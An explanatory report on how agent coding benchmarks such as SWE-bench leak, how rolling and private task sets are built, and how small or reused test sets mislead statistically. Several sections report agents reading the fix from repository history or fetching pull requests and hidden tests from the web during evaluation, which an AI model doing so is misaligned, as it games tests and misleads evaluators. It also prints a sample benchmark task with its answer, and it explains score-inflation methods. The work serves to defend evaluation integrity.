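# Continuously refreshed and privately held task sets for agent benchmarks

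## How public agent benchmarks leak and what can be done about it

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI system must complete by acting over many steps, such as reading, editing and running code, while automatic tests or human graders decide whether it succeeded. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and outsiders use them to compare models and judge how fast the field is progressing. Most well-known benchmarks are public, so anyone can download the tasks and often the answers. This lets other researchers inspect the tasks and repeat the measurement, but it also makes the answers available to the systems being tested, so a high score may partly reflect access to existing answers.

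To address leaks, benchmark maintainers have tried using tasks too recent for any model to have trained on, keeping tasks secret, or both. How much either approach helps depends on how the answers leaked.

### One task, from bug report to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most coding benchmarks of this type. SWE stands for software engineering. The benchmark draws its tasks from open-source software on GitHub, a site where developers store each project's code and all its earlier versions in a repository. Each recorded change is called a commit. Users report bugs or request features in "issues". A developer can address an issue by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. A merged pull request that resolves an issue therefore provides both a task and a solution, and if the developer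 also wrote tests, they can be used to grade other solutions.

The task django\_\_django-11099 comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Its issue text is Grosse's bug report, *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checks each new username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `$` is meant to match the end of the name. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepts a username that ends with one. Grosse suggests replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

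The agent receives this text and the repository as it stood before the fix. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, list what the benchmark keeps back for grading:

- The gold patch is the code change that humans originally merged. A post from the company behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), prints this one: it replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines of one file.
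- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the bug. A later version of Django's test file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, has checks of this sort, in which both username validators must reject a name that ends in a line break.
- Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass before the fix and must still pass after it. The same file checks, for instance, that Django refuses "godzilla" as too common a password, which no change to the username pattern should disturb.

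The grading software applies the agent's change to the old code and runs both groups of tests. The agent resolves the task only if all the tests pass, and its resolved rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Any change that passes the tests counts, even if it differs from the gold patch. The Django example is tiny. On average, a SWE-bench issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines, and the gold patch edits about 33 lines.

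Grosse nearly states the answer in the bug report. Brand and Denain defend such cases because real bug reports often include a suggested fix. This seems right, since whoever fixed the Django bug could read the same text. The leaks that matter for secret and fresh task sets are those that give the agent something the original engineer did not have.

### How SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified came about

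Jimenez and colleagues began with 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which left 11,407 candidates. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after the fix, and dropped those that would not install or had no test that went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. They wrote that because the procedure needs little manual work, one could keep adding tasks from issues newer than any given model's training data. But in June 2025 Brand and Denain still described the set as static, and half the issues in its best-known subset dated from 2020 or earlier.

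That subset, SWE-bench Verified, had a different purpose, which was to remove faulty tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that some of the original tasks were close to impossible, for example because a hidden test required the exact wording of a warning that the issue text never mentioned. OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and discarded any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious fault. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would take more than an hour.

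The review improved the questions but did not reduce their exposure. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that the tasks came from public repositories and so were probably in the training data of models trained on internet text. The answers were also easy to find. SWE-bench's dataset guide lists the gold patch as a field in each downloadable record, with the advice "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

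### Contamination, run-time lookup and targeting

The term "contamination" is more useful if it refers only to a model's exposure during training to a benchmark's tasks or answers, though people often use it for everything that inflates a public score. SWE-bench tasks can contaminate a model without anyone being careless, because public repositories are an important source of training data and the fix to the username bug is part of Django's later code. Brand and Denain add that some open training datasets also contain GitHub issues and pull requests. A contaminated model might reproduce the fix from memory, or it might only be better at guessing which file to open. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) warns that the scores may reflect recall rather than skill.

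With run-time lookup, an agent that hasn't memorized an answer can still find it during the test, in the repository's history or on the web, instead of working it out. Part of the problem dates to 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues copied each repository with its complete history so that later changes to the original could not break a task. They set up each task by returning the working files to the version before the fix, but the commit containing the fix stayed in the history. This did no harm at the time because the models had no command line. They received the issue and some source files in a prompt and wrote a patch. An agent that can run commands can list all the commits, including later ones, and read the fix.

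The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) describes isolated environments without later commits as typical practice, but benchmarks have not always followed it. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the containers (packaged working environments) of SWE-bench Multilingual, which extends SWE-bench to more programming languages, still held the reference fixes because the set-up code had removed later history only from Python projects. Agents can also find solutions on the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain describes agents that fetched the merged pull request from GitHub, and one that came across a copy of the benchmark itself with the hidden tests and gold patch visible.

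It is not always clear when reading a repository's history counts as looking up the answer, since engineers read old commits all the time. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, includes instructions for judging whether an agent cheated, which treat earlier commits as normal debugging material and the later fix as a leak. But *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that when an old bug has come back, even an earlier commit may contain the answer. Its default set-up therefore replaces the whole history with a single new commit. This is safer, but it removes information a real engineer would have.

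Targeting means developing or tuning a system towards a known benchmark or its format, with or without seeing its exact tasks. The SWE-bench paper openly describes an early example. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 repositories that supplied no test tasks, then trained two models of their own on the roughly 10,000 pairs that were not too long. This training data matched the test's format but included none of its answers. Such data has since become easy to produce. Jiang and colleagues note that the automated pipelines that build test tasks can also build training tasks.

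Developers can also tune the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a budget during a test. Brand and Denain warn that a harness optimised for SWE-bench Verified may not carry over to ordinary work. Whether targeting a benchmark is a fault is debatable, because practice at fixing bugs may well make a model better at it. The score is misleading to the extent that the gain is limited to the kind of task in the benchmark, here small, clearly described repairs in Python, nearly half of them in Django.

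### What fresh tasks and secret tasks can fix

Benchmarks can limit contamination by using recent tasks. If a task's issue and fix both date from after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, the model cannot have learned that answer in training. Newer models with later cutoffs may have. Even when the task is new to a model, the surrounding code may not be. A Django bug from last month, for example, is in a codebase that has been in models' training data for years.

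Using fresh tasks does not stop an agent from looking up the answer at run time. SWE-bench-style tasks are built from fixes that have already been merged, so each answer is public before its task is released.

Keeping tasks private can be the stronger protection against contamination, but it keeps the answers out of training data only if the underlying code is also unpublished. When a hidden task comes from a public repository, the benchmark's maintainers have hidden only their choice of task, and the issue and its fix remain on GitHub, where anyone can collect them for training. For example, in the test split of SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks involve images, the SWE-bench guide shows blank fields for the gold patch and tests, but the underlying projects are open source. Using unpublished code also keeps the answers off the web, so agents can keep using their normal tools. Jain gives this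 as one reason Cursor prefers tests from non-public repositories, such as its own CursorBench. Even then, the working copy must not contain the later commits.

OpenAI argues for tasks that experts write privately from scratch, as they did for its GDPval benchmark. These tasks have no earlier public fix to find, but OpenAI concedes that the approach takes a lot of resources.

Controlling the test environment stops agents from looking up solutions to tasks taken from public repositories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that when the institute runs the benchmark, it blocks network access and removes all repository history after the original issue. All of these measures are less effective against targeting. Hidden or renewed tasks prevent a developer from tuning to particular questions, but the format stays known, and a developer can generate thousands of tasks in that format without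 seeing one from the test.

### Rolling, private and semi-private sets

The maintainers of a rolling set add newly created tasks on a schedule so that they can compute scores on recent tasks only. SWE-rebench does this with an automated pipeline that continually collects and checks tasks from GitHub. Because the test changes from month to month, Jiang and colleagues recommend fixed sets for comparing methods and continuously updated ones for judging the newest models. They also doubt that automated construction can guarantee the quality of each task.

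A private set consists of tasks that the maintainers never publish. Some private sets are held-out sets, which maintainers use to check whether scores on a public set are inflated. Others are commercial sets, made from companies' proprietary code. Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has a public set and one of each kind of private set.

A semi-private set consists of unpublished tasks that the maintainers send to outside companies' models for testing, so some leakage is possible. Many leading models run only on computers their owners control, so anyone testing one has to send the questions to those computers. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, scores commercial models on such a set. Strictly, a private set becomes semi-private the first time its maintainers test an outside company's model on it over the internet, even if they still call it private.

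### From 2023 to October 2026

SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, and its first successors, including SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, focused on the quality and range of the tasks. Outside coding, ARC Prize was already testing commercial models on semi-private puzzles in 2024. The rolling coding sets SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live followed in 2025, as did SWE-bench Pro, which keeps some of its tasks private. In February 2026, after an audit found signs of contamination, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. In the interim, it recommended another public set, the open part of SWE-bench Pro.

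Meanwhile, attention was shifting from the tasks to the environment around them. According to Jain, the SWE-bench maintainers removed later history from their environment images and cleaned them further in early 2026. In June, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reported that the public containers of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended four months earlier, still included the commits with the fixes.

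## Turning new repository issues into test tasks

The slow part of making a SWE-bench-style task is getting old software to run. Merged fixes that come with tests can mostly be found by searching, but every project needs its own Python version, libraries and test command, and these change as the project does. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up environments by hand took over 200 hours for SWE-Gym, an earlier task collection, and that Multi-SWE-bench took 68 expert annotators about a year to produce 1,632 tasks. That is too slow for adding new tasks every month. In 2025, three projects automated the setup. SWE-rebench, from the cloud-computing company Nebius, and SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, used language models for this work. The smaller SWE-MERA builds its tasks in containers that start from a standard Python image, and uses a language model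 only to judge the finished tasks.

### SWE-rebench: installation recipes

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) starts from GitHub Archive, a daily public record of GitHub events, and from local copies of repositories with their full histories. It gathers about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues created before 1 May 2025. The pull requests come from more than 30,000 permissively licensed repositories whose code is over 75% Python.

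The first round of filtering doesn't run any code. A pull request stays in if its developers merged it into the main branch, it isn't linked to several issues, and it changed 1 to 15 files, including both tests and other code. The issue text only has to be longer than ten characters. This left about 153,400 candidates. The pipeline then separates the developers' changes to test files from the gold patch.

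Badertdinov and colleagues corrected a fault in the original SWE-bench method, which compares the code before the developer started with the code after the merge. If other people's changes reached the main branch in between, the comparison includes them, and the hidden tests may check for something the issue never mentioned. SWE-rebench replaces the merged code with the last commit on the developer's own branch, if that branch still exists.

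The pipeline then groups candidate tasks by project version and uses one environment for each group, modelled on its most recent task. All tasks under version 1.2, for example, share an environment. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, picks the files likely to explain installation from the repository's file list. It then reads them and writes a "recipe", a short structured record that ordinary scripts can follow. For the code checker flake8-bugbear, which supported Python 3.6 to 3.10, the model chose 3.9 as a safe middle option. It copied the install command from the project's documentation, listed five extra packages and gave the command that runs the tests.

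The model writes up to three recipes per task. If one fails, the model uses the error log to try to repair it. Badertdinov and colleagues obtained a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. They also tried an interactive agent that could run commands and see the results. In a trial on 18 SWE-bench tasks, the agent configured 8, the same number as the recipe method with three attempts, but it used far more computing, so they kept the recipe method. Allowing ten attempts raised the recipe method's total only to 9.

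In the last step, the pipeline builds a container for each candidate and runs the code. As in SWE-bench, it checks for at least one fail-to-pass test. It also drops the candidate if any of the developer's tests fails after the gold patch is applied. Once a set-up works, the pipeline records the exact version of every library so that later rebuilds use the same ones. About one in seven candidates remained, giving 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. A second language model rates each task's clarity, difficulty and tests, with only moderate accuracy.

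Most of these tasks are for training agents. The benchmark began with 294 of them, from 169 repositories. Each issue had to date from 2025, be in English and contain 16 to 1,000 words. The gold patch could touch at most three files, and the model's difficulty rating had to be low or moderate. Badertdinov and colleagues also dropped tasks whose tests crashed because they called something that did not exist yet. In such tasks, the agent may have to guess the name of a function that the issue never mentions. Since February 2026, according to the project's leaderboard page, SWE-rebench (2026), some tasks have come with the names, signatures and descriptions of the functions that the tests call, which lets larger tasks into the set.

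### SWE-bench-Live: agents that set up the software

To choose repositories for Microsoft's pipeline, Zhang and colleagues started in April 2025 with 8,577 that were mainly in Python and had more than 1,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. They kept the 3,316 with more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 forks (copies made by other users) and at least 60% Python code. Of these, 2,609 had valid open-source licences. The pipeline then collected these repositories' issues that had been opened since January 2024 and whose fixes also changed the tests.

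Where SWE-rebench uses scripts, SWE-bench-Live uses an agent system called RepoLaunch, which works on one task at a time:

1. A language model picks out the files that explain how to set up the project.
2. It chooses a base container with a suitable version of Python.
3. A setup agent opens a command line in the container and tries to install the project and run its tests. It sees the result of each command before choosing the next, and it can search the web or the project's issue tracker when it gets stuck.
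4. A verifying agent takes over when the setup agent thinks it has finished or runs out of steps. It works out a test command that prints a result for every single test, then runs it. It may not repair anything. If it finds problems, it reports them and the setup agent tries again.
5. If the tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container for reuse.

The verifying agent's instructions allow a few failing tests, as long as most pass. This is reasonable because real projects often have some broken tests, and the pipeline separately identifies the tests it will use for grading.

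Old projects often fail to install because their developers did not specify library versions. The installer then fetches the newest version, which may no longer work with the old code. Zhang and colleagues put a filter between the installer and Python's package index, so that the installer can fetch only versions that existed at the time of the task's starting commit. They say this significantly improved the success rate. SWE-rebench instead freezes whatever versions worked on the first successful build, which protects later rebuilds but does not help with the first.

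The pipeline then checks for a fail-to-pass test, as SWE-rebench does. Because some tests pass or fail at random, Zhang and colleagues run the tests several times and discard any task whose results vary. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 1,865 tests that must keep passing, so a single unreliable test could cause a correct solution to be marked as failing.

The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, compared with 12 in SWE-bench. About a quarter of the tasks (323) came from just three projects: the package manager Conan, the template checker cfn-lint and the plotting library Matplotlib.

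### SWE-MERA and the yield of the pipelines

*SWE-MERA* (Adamenko, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) reports how many candidates remained after each filtering step. For the first five months of 2025, the pipeline started with about 110,000 active Python repositories, each with at least ten stars and ten forks. These held 55,000 closed issues that matched exactly one merged pull request. Checks on the text and the code changes left 30,000. The pipeline could build the software well enough for one test to pass for only 9,000 of those, and only 1,600 behaved correctly when run from start to finish. A language model then scored the tasks, and the pipeline removed any in the lowest quarter for task correctness, test correctness or test completeness, leaving 528.

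Adamenko and colleagues had 728 tasks available, dating from September 2024 to June 2025. They estimate that they could collect about 10,000 by going further back in time, which they say would take additional work. Because the 10,000 includes tasks they had not yet collected, the ratio of the two figures, about 7%, is not the share of candidates that became usable tasks.

| | SWE-rebench | SWE-bench-Live | SWE-MERA (January to May 2025) |
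|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories at the start | over 30,000 | 8,577 | about 110,000 |
| Repositories with a working task | 3,468 | 93 | 668 |
| Working tasks | 21,336 | 1,319 | about 1,600 |
| Tasks in the first test set | 294 | 1,319 | 528 |
| Date used to select tasks | issue opened | issue opened | fix merged |

In all three projects, most repositories yield no tasks. Some have no suitable fix in the period, but many are excluded because automated tools could not install them or read their test results. The surviving tasks therefore come disproportionately from tidy projects with standard tools, and there's no reason to think these are typical of software in general. Automatic collection also means running code that nobody on the team has read. Adamenko and colleagues scanned their 668 repositories for known viruses and got two hits. Both were security tools, so the signatures may well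 have been there for good reason, but the team concluded that the pipeline needs a routine scan.

### When a task counts as new

Whether a task is new depends on the model being tested. SWE-rebench records when each issue and pull request appeared and compares these dates with the model's release date. It shows a score in red as potentially contaminated if the score includes any task whose issue is older than the model's release.

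Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 October 2025 and states that its training data ends on 30 June 2025. Three tasks are available:

| Task | Issue opened | Fix merged | After the stated cutoff? | After the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 March 2025 | 2 April 2025 | no | no |
| B | 20 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | yes | no |
| C | 8 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | yes | yes |

Task A could be in the training data, and task C could not. The two rules disagree about task B. If the stated cutoff is right and covers all the training data, B was not in that data and is a fair test. But developers train models in stages, and a stated cutoff may describe only the first and largest one. Data for later stages, which often includes coding problems, could be from August. Outsiders can't check, because few developers publish their training data. The release date is public, and a task that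 appeared after a model version's release can't have been in that version's training data, whatever the true cutoff is.

The release-date rule is therefore safer, but it discards good evidence if B was in fact unseen. It also leaves a model with no clean tasks on the day it comes out, when people most want a score. The February 2026 leaderboard has 57 tasks from that month. GPT-5.4, whose version name carries the date 5 March 2026, is newer than all of them, so its whole February score is suspect under the maintainers' own rule. The maintainers publish such scores with a warning instead of waiting.

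Zhang and colleagues applied a looser standard. They called SWE-bench-Live contamination-resistant because its issues date from January 2024 or later, but all four models they tested came out after that, from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025. The task set ends on 20 April 2025, so only the last week of tasks would count as new for GPT-4.1 under the release-date rule. The set's freshness therefore depended on trusting the model developers' stated cutoffs, although GPT-4.1 had not necessarily seen the earlier tasks.

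SWE-MERA dates each task by when its fix was merged, so a bug reported in 2022 and fixed in May 2025 can enter the May 2025 batch. A model released between those dates could not have trained on the final fix, but it could have trained on the bug report and years of discussion about how to solve the problem. SWE-rebench avoids this by using the issue date.

The rule also assumes that the tested model is the one released on the recorded date. If a company quietly updates the model without changing its name, the comparison fails. Version names that include a date, as GPT-5.4's does, make this less likely.

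Choosing tasks by date does not stop an agent from looking up answers during a run, so SWE-rebench's maintainers also turn off web search in the coding products Claude Code and Codex. Junie, a third product, had no such setting, so they checked by hand that its runs had not relied on web searches beyond the task's own repository.

### Update records up to October 2026

SWE-rebench added new tasks almost every month for most of a year. Its news log lists tests in June 2025 on tasks from May and in July on tasks from June, and its leaderboard has notes for every month from August 2025 to February 2026. The batches were small, with 47 tasks in November and 57 in February. But the maintainers' method page still lists adding problems on a regular schedule as a goal.

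Updates then seem to have become less regular. In early May 2026 the newest note on the leaderboard was still February's. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the next update added 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May, and that the project had moved from small monthly updates to larger batches. The maintainers' own pages do not confirm this. *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026), a dataset page that one of the project's authors published on 25 June, lists 860 Python tasks and describes monthly splits. Both accounts could be true, since the maintainers could sort tasks by month and still release several months together. The gap in March and April fits AI-Radar's account. If that account is right, the supply of tasks had not grown, since 110 tasks over about two and a half months is roughly 44 a month.

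SWE-rebench may also have moved beyond Python. A short news item, 0dev's *SWE-rebench Benchmark Releases Multilingual Update for Software Engineering Tasks*, describes an expansion to Go, Java, Rust and TypeScript by July 2026. This is weak evidence, and Andriushchenko's page from a month earlier mentions only Python.

SWE-bench-Live's maintainers have promised monthly updates since the project began, but their dated notes show only two in 2025. According to the project's website, SWE-bench-Live (2025), the dataset reached 1,565 tasks, drawn from 164 repositories, in June 2025. In September the maintainers added tasks up to August and said in the project's SWE-bench-Live guide on GitHub that they planned to add 50 newly verified tasks a month. Later announcements cover other kinds of task. The main SWE-bench-Live guide dates a multi-language set to January 2026 and a set for Windows to March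 2026. The maintainers may also have added Python tasks without announcing them.

The size of the newer sets is uncertain. In mid-March 2026, the project's SWE-bench-Live listing on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face showed 413 multi-language tasks and 4 Windows tasks. A BrightCoding blog post, *SWE-bench-Live*, gives 743 multi-language tasks and 61 Windows tasks. The listing is better evidence for that date because the maintainers publish it, but they had updated the Windows set only two days earlier, so the blog's figures could be more recent.

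Under the September 2025 plan, the maintainers froze the "lite" and "verified" parts of SWE-bench-Live to keep leaderboard scores comparable and testing affordable. Only the full test set keeps growing. The original lite set has 300 tasks from October 2024 to March 2025. A score quoted in 2026 on a frozen set like this is a score on a static benchmark, even though the name includes "Live".

SWE-MERA's promised update schedule is unclear. Adamenko and colleagues write in one place that the pipeline runs every month and in another that they plan to run it every quarter, collecting three months of data at a time.

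### Running costs

Collecting tasks now takes fairly little effort. Adamenko and colleagues could fetch a month of relevant GitHub data in two days with one ordinary access token. Running the surviving candidates in their five-month collection from start to finish took another two days. SWE-rebench needs more infrastructure, because each of its 153,400 candidates could have up to three recipes to install and test. Badertdinov and colleagues spread this work over a cluster of computers and kept local copies of popular libraries.

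Each new batch of tasks requires testing the models again. An agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, so Badertdinov and colleagues run each model five times on all 294 tasks, for a total of 1,470 attempts per model. A single run of DeepSeek-V3, the largest model they ran on their own machines, took about seven hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, so five runs would take about 35 hours. Zhang and colleagues ran each model only once on SWE-bench-Live and said they had no budget for repeats.

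SWE-rebench's leaderboard now reports an average cost per problem, which allows a rough estimate of what it costs to run a system on one batch. Running the 57 tasks of February 2026 five times each takes 285 attempts. If the listed cost is for one attempt, the batch would cost about $320 for Claude Opus 4.6 ($1.12 per attempt), $1,400 for Claude Code ($4.91) and $23 for GLM-4.5 Air ($0.08). Running all 34 systems with February scores would cost roughly $6,700. Costs also depend heavily on settings. The average for Claude Sonnet 4 fell from $5.29 per problem in August 2025 to $0.91 in September, after the maintainers turned on caching, which makes it cheaper for a model to reread text it has already processed.

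A few thousand dollars a month is not much for a cloud company, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and StepFun have given the project free credits. Staff time is probably the larger burden. In their notes, the maintainers describe products that stop to ask a question and never produce a patch, models that need a different interface, and systems they had to rerun after finding a better configuration. SWE-MERA avoids most of this work by asking participants to run their own agents and submit the results, but this gives its maintainers less control over how the tests are run.

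Maintainers of a rolling set also need to run old models on the new tasks. Otherwise, when the top score rises from one batch to the next, nobody can tell whether the models got better or the tasks got easier. SWE-rebench's maintainers keep testing old models only for a while. Of the 97 entries on the leaderboard, 63 have no score for February 2026. One of these is Claude Opus 4.5, which was added in late November 2025 and led the ranking on the October 2025 tasks. Models with scores on neighbouring batches still provide a link between them, but the January and February 2026 tests were not quite the same, because in February the maintainers also removed the worked example from the agent's instructions and dropped the 80-step limit.

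### Old tasks as training data

A batch starts to lose its value as a test as soon as it is public. In July 2025, SWE-rebench's maintainers released a dataset of all the leaderboard's problems with ready-made containers. Since September, the leaderboard has also linked to the original pull requests. This lets outsiders inspect the tasks and repeat the tests, but it also gives model developers problems with working environments and automatic grading, which is what they need to train a coding agent by trial and error.

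Badertdinov and colleagues planned for this second use of SWE-rebench. They built the 21,336 tasks mainly as training material and included the 294 test tasks in the same release. Other people have since recorded agents working on the tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* draws on public step-by-step records of one agent on 6,271 of them, and a developer could train a new model to imitate successful runs of this kind. Developers of commercial models rarely say whether they have trained on former test tasks, so the number used this way is unknown. But a model released in late 2026 could have been trained on every batch from 2025, with the answers, and in the same format as the next test.

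## What small and reused test sets can show statistically

Fresh and private task sets are usually small because good tasks take effort to make. Maintainers may also use one set to score many models, or many versions of one model. A small set makes each score imprecise, and reuse lets developers benefit from that imprecision. Both problems can occur even if no developer has seen the tasks.

### Sampling error

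The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of those that its maintainers could have collected. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how well a score estimates the resolved rate over the whole pool. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between the two. If an agent tries each of n tasks once and resolves a share p of them, then

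SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

According to AI-Radar, SWE-rebench's spring 2026 update has 110 tasks. If an agent resolves half of them, the standard error is √(0.25 / 110) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from about 41% to 59%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. At the same 50% rate, the standard error is 6.6 points on 57 tasks and 2.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

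When one model takes two separate sets of tasks, the errors combine:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For two batches of 110 tasks with scores of about 50%, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so a drop of up to 13 points from one batch to the next is within the usual range of chance. If the older set has 500 tasks and the newer one 110, the standard error is still 5.3 points, because most of it comes from the smaller set.

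Real sets are often less precise than this because their tasks are not independent draws. An agent that does well on one Django bug will probably do well on others. Miller gives a correction for such clusters, which roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test where many questions shared a passage. Suppose the 110 tasks come from ten repositories with 11 tasks each, and results within a repository have a correlation of only 0.1. The variance (the square of the standard error) then doubles, so the standard error rises from 4.8 to 6.7 points.

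### More runs or more tasks

An agent's score also varies between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Setting the models' temperature (the randomness in their choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation.

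A lead from a single run can disappear when someone repeats the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes two configurations whose scores differed by 0.054 on a set of five tasks scored from 0 to 1. After three runs of each, the difference was 0.0035, and its confidence interval included zero. Most of the original lead had come from one unusually low score on one task.

Repeating runs cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

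Variance = (V + R / K) / n

V measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, R is the average run-to-run variance on a single task, and K is the number of runs per task. Increasing K reduces only R / K. In Miller's example, chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V = 1/12 and R = 1/6. On 110 tasks, the standard error is then 4.8 points with one run per task, 3.3 with five and 2.8 with an unlimited number. Running each of 330 tasks once would also give a standard error of 2.8 points.

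Repeated runs can help less with real agents, which solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the coding model Devstral 2 averaged 63.5%, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula for a single run on 500 tasks gives a total standard error of about 2.2 points, so run-to-run noise made up only about a quarter of the variance. If the same proportion held on 110 tasks, running each model five times, as SWE-rebench does, would reduce the standard error from 4.6 points to 4.1.

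*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that someone interested only in the specific questions on a test can ignore the error from having few of them. But anyone who uses a gap between old and new tasks as evidence of contamination is making a claim about old and new tasks in general, so this error matters.

### Two models on the same tasks

Comparing two models on the same set is more precise than comparing one model on two sets. If the set happens to be easy, both models score higher, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of that luck. Miller recommends analyzing the difference between the two models' scores on each task.

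Suppose model A resolves 60 of 110 tasks and model B resolves 50, a lead of 9.1 percentage points for A. Both resolve 44, A alone resolves 16, and B alone resolves 6. Because the models took the same tasks, only the 22 tasks where they disagree add uncertainty. The standard error of the lead is then about 4.2 points, and the lead is just significant at the usual 5% level. If the models had taken separate sets of 110 tasks, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the lead could easily be chance.

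When a model scores lower on new tasks than on old ones, the drop can reflect contamination, sampling error in both sets, and any difference in difficulty. Comparing two models' drops on the same two sets is more informative about contamination, because sampling error and differences in difficulty then partly cancel.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer has 20 equally good variants of an agent, each with a true resolved rate of 50%. The maintainers score all of them on 120 hidden tasks, and the developer announces only the best result. The overstatement can be worked out in three steps:

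1. The standard error of each score is √(0.25 / 120), or 4.56 points.
2. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. As a rough check, a single draw falls below 1.82 standard errors about 96.6% of the time, and the chance that all 20 do so is 0.966 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about one half.
3. Multiplying 4.56 by 1.87 gives 8.5 points.

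The developer would therefore announce about 58.5% for an agent whose true rate is 50%, without having seen any of the tasks.

The calculation assumes independent errors, which is too pessimistic for variants of one model because they tend to fail on the same tasks. If their scores have a correlation of r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this correlation in a family of closely related small models and found 0.46 or 0.92, depending on whether individual questions or whole subjects were treated as the random draws. Those values would reduce the 8.5-point overstatement to 6.3 or 2.4 points. The models were not coding agents, so the figures are only a guide.

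Even a developer with only one variant can inflate its score by running it repeatedly and reporting the best result. With Devstral 2's run-to-run noise scaled to 120 tasks, the best of 20 identical runs would be, on average, about 4 points above the variant's expected score.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena, which ranks chat models by users' votes, let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Yang and Chen cite a case in which Meta tried 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Outsiders usually can't correct for this selection because they don't know how many variants were tested or how similar they were.

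### Learning from earlier scores

A developer can also use each score to decide what to try next. This is called adaptive reuse, and it can do more damage than choosing the best of a fixed list. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a competition with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers do well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on other questions.

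Random guessing doesn't produce working code, so this attack doesn't carry over directly to coding agents. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes a closer parallel, in which an attacker randomly assigns each question to one of two language models and uses the scores to find assignments that happen to suit the test. In principle, a developer with two coding agents could do the same.

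Two mechanisms from 2015 limit what a participant can learn from scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. It needs an open set, which the developer can study freely, and a hidden one. For each model it proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the model's scores on the two sets.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, which includes some random noise, it releases only the open-set score. The developer learns that the two roughly agree.
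3. If the difference is larger, it releases the hidden-set score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer is then close to the model's true score, even if the developer chose each model based on earlier answers. The required size of the hidden set grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it grows much faster with the budget. The guarantee holds if the hidden tasks are independent draws from one population and the developer learns about them only through the mechanism. The mechanism would be a poor fit for a benchmark whose private tasks are harder than its public ones, because the gap between public and private scores would exceed the threshold for almost every model and use up budget.

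Blum and Hardt's Ladder keeps track of the best score so far. When a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so the participant cannot tell whether the submission fell just short or did far worse. In the practical version, the margin is about one standard error of the task-by-task difference between the new submission and the leader. In the example with models A and B, a newcomer would need to resolve about five more tasks than the leader to change the released score.

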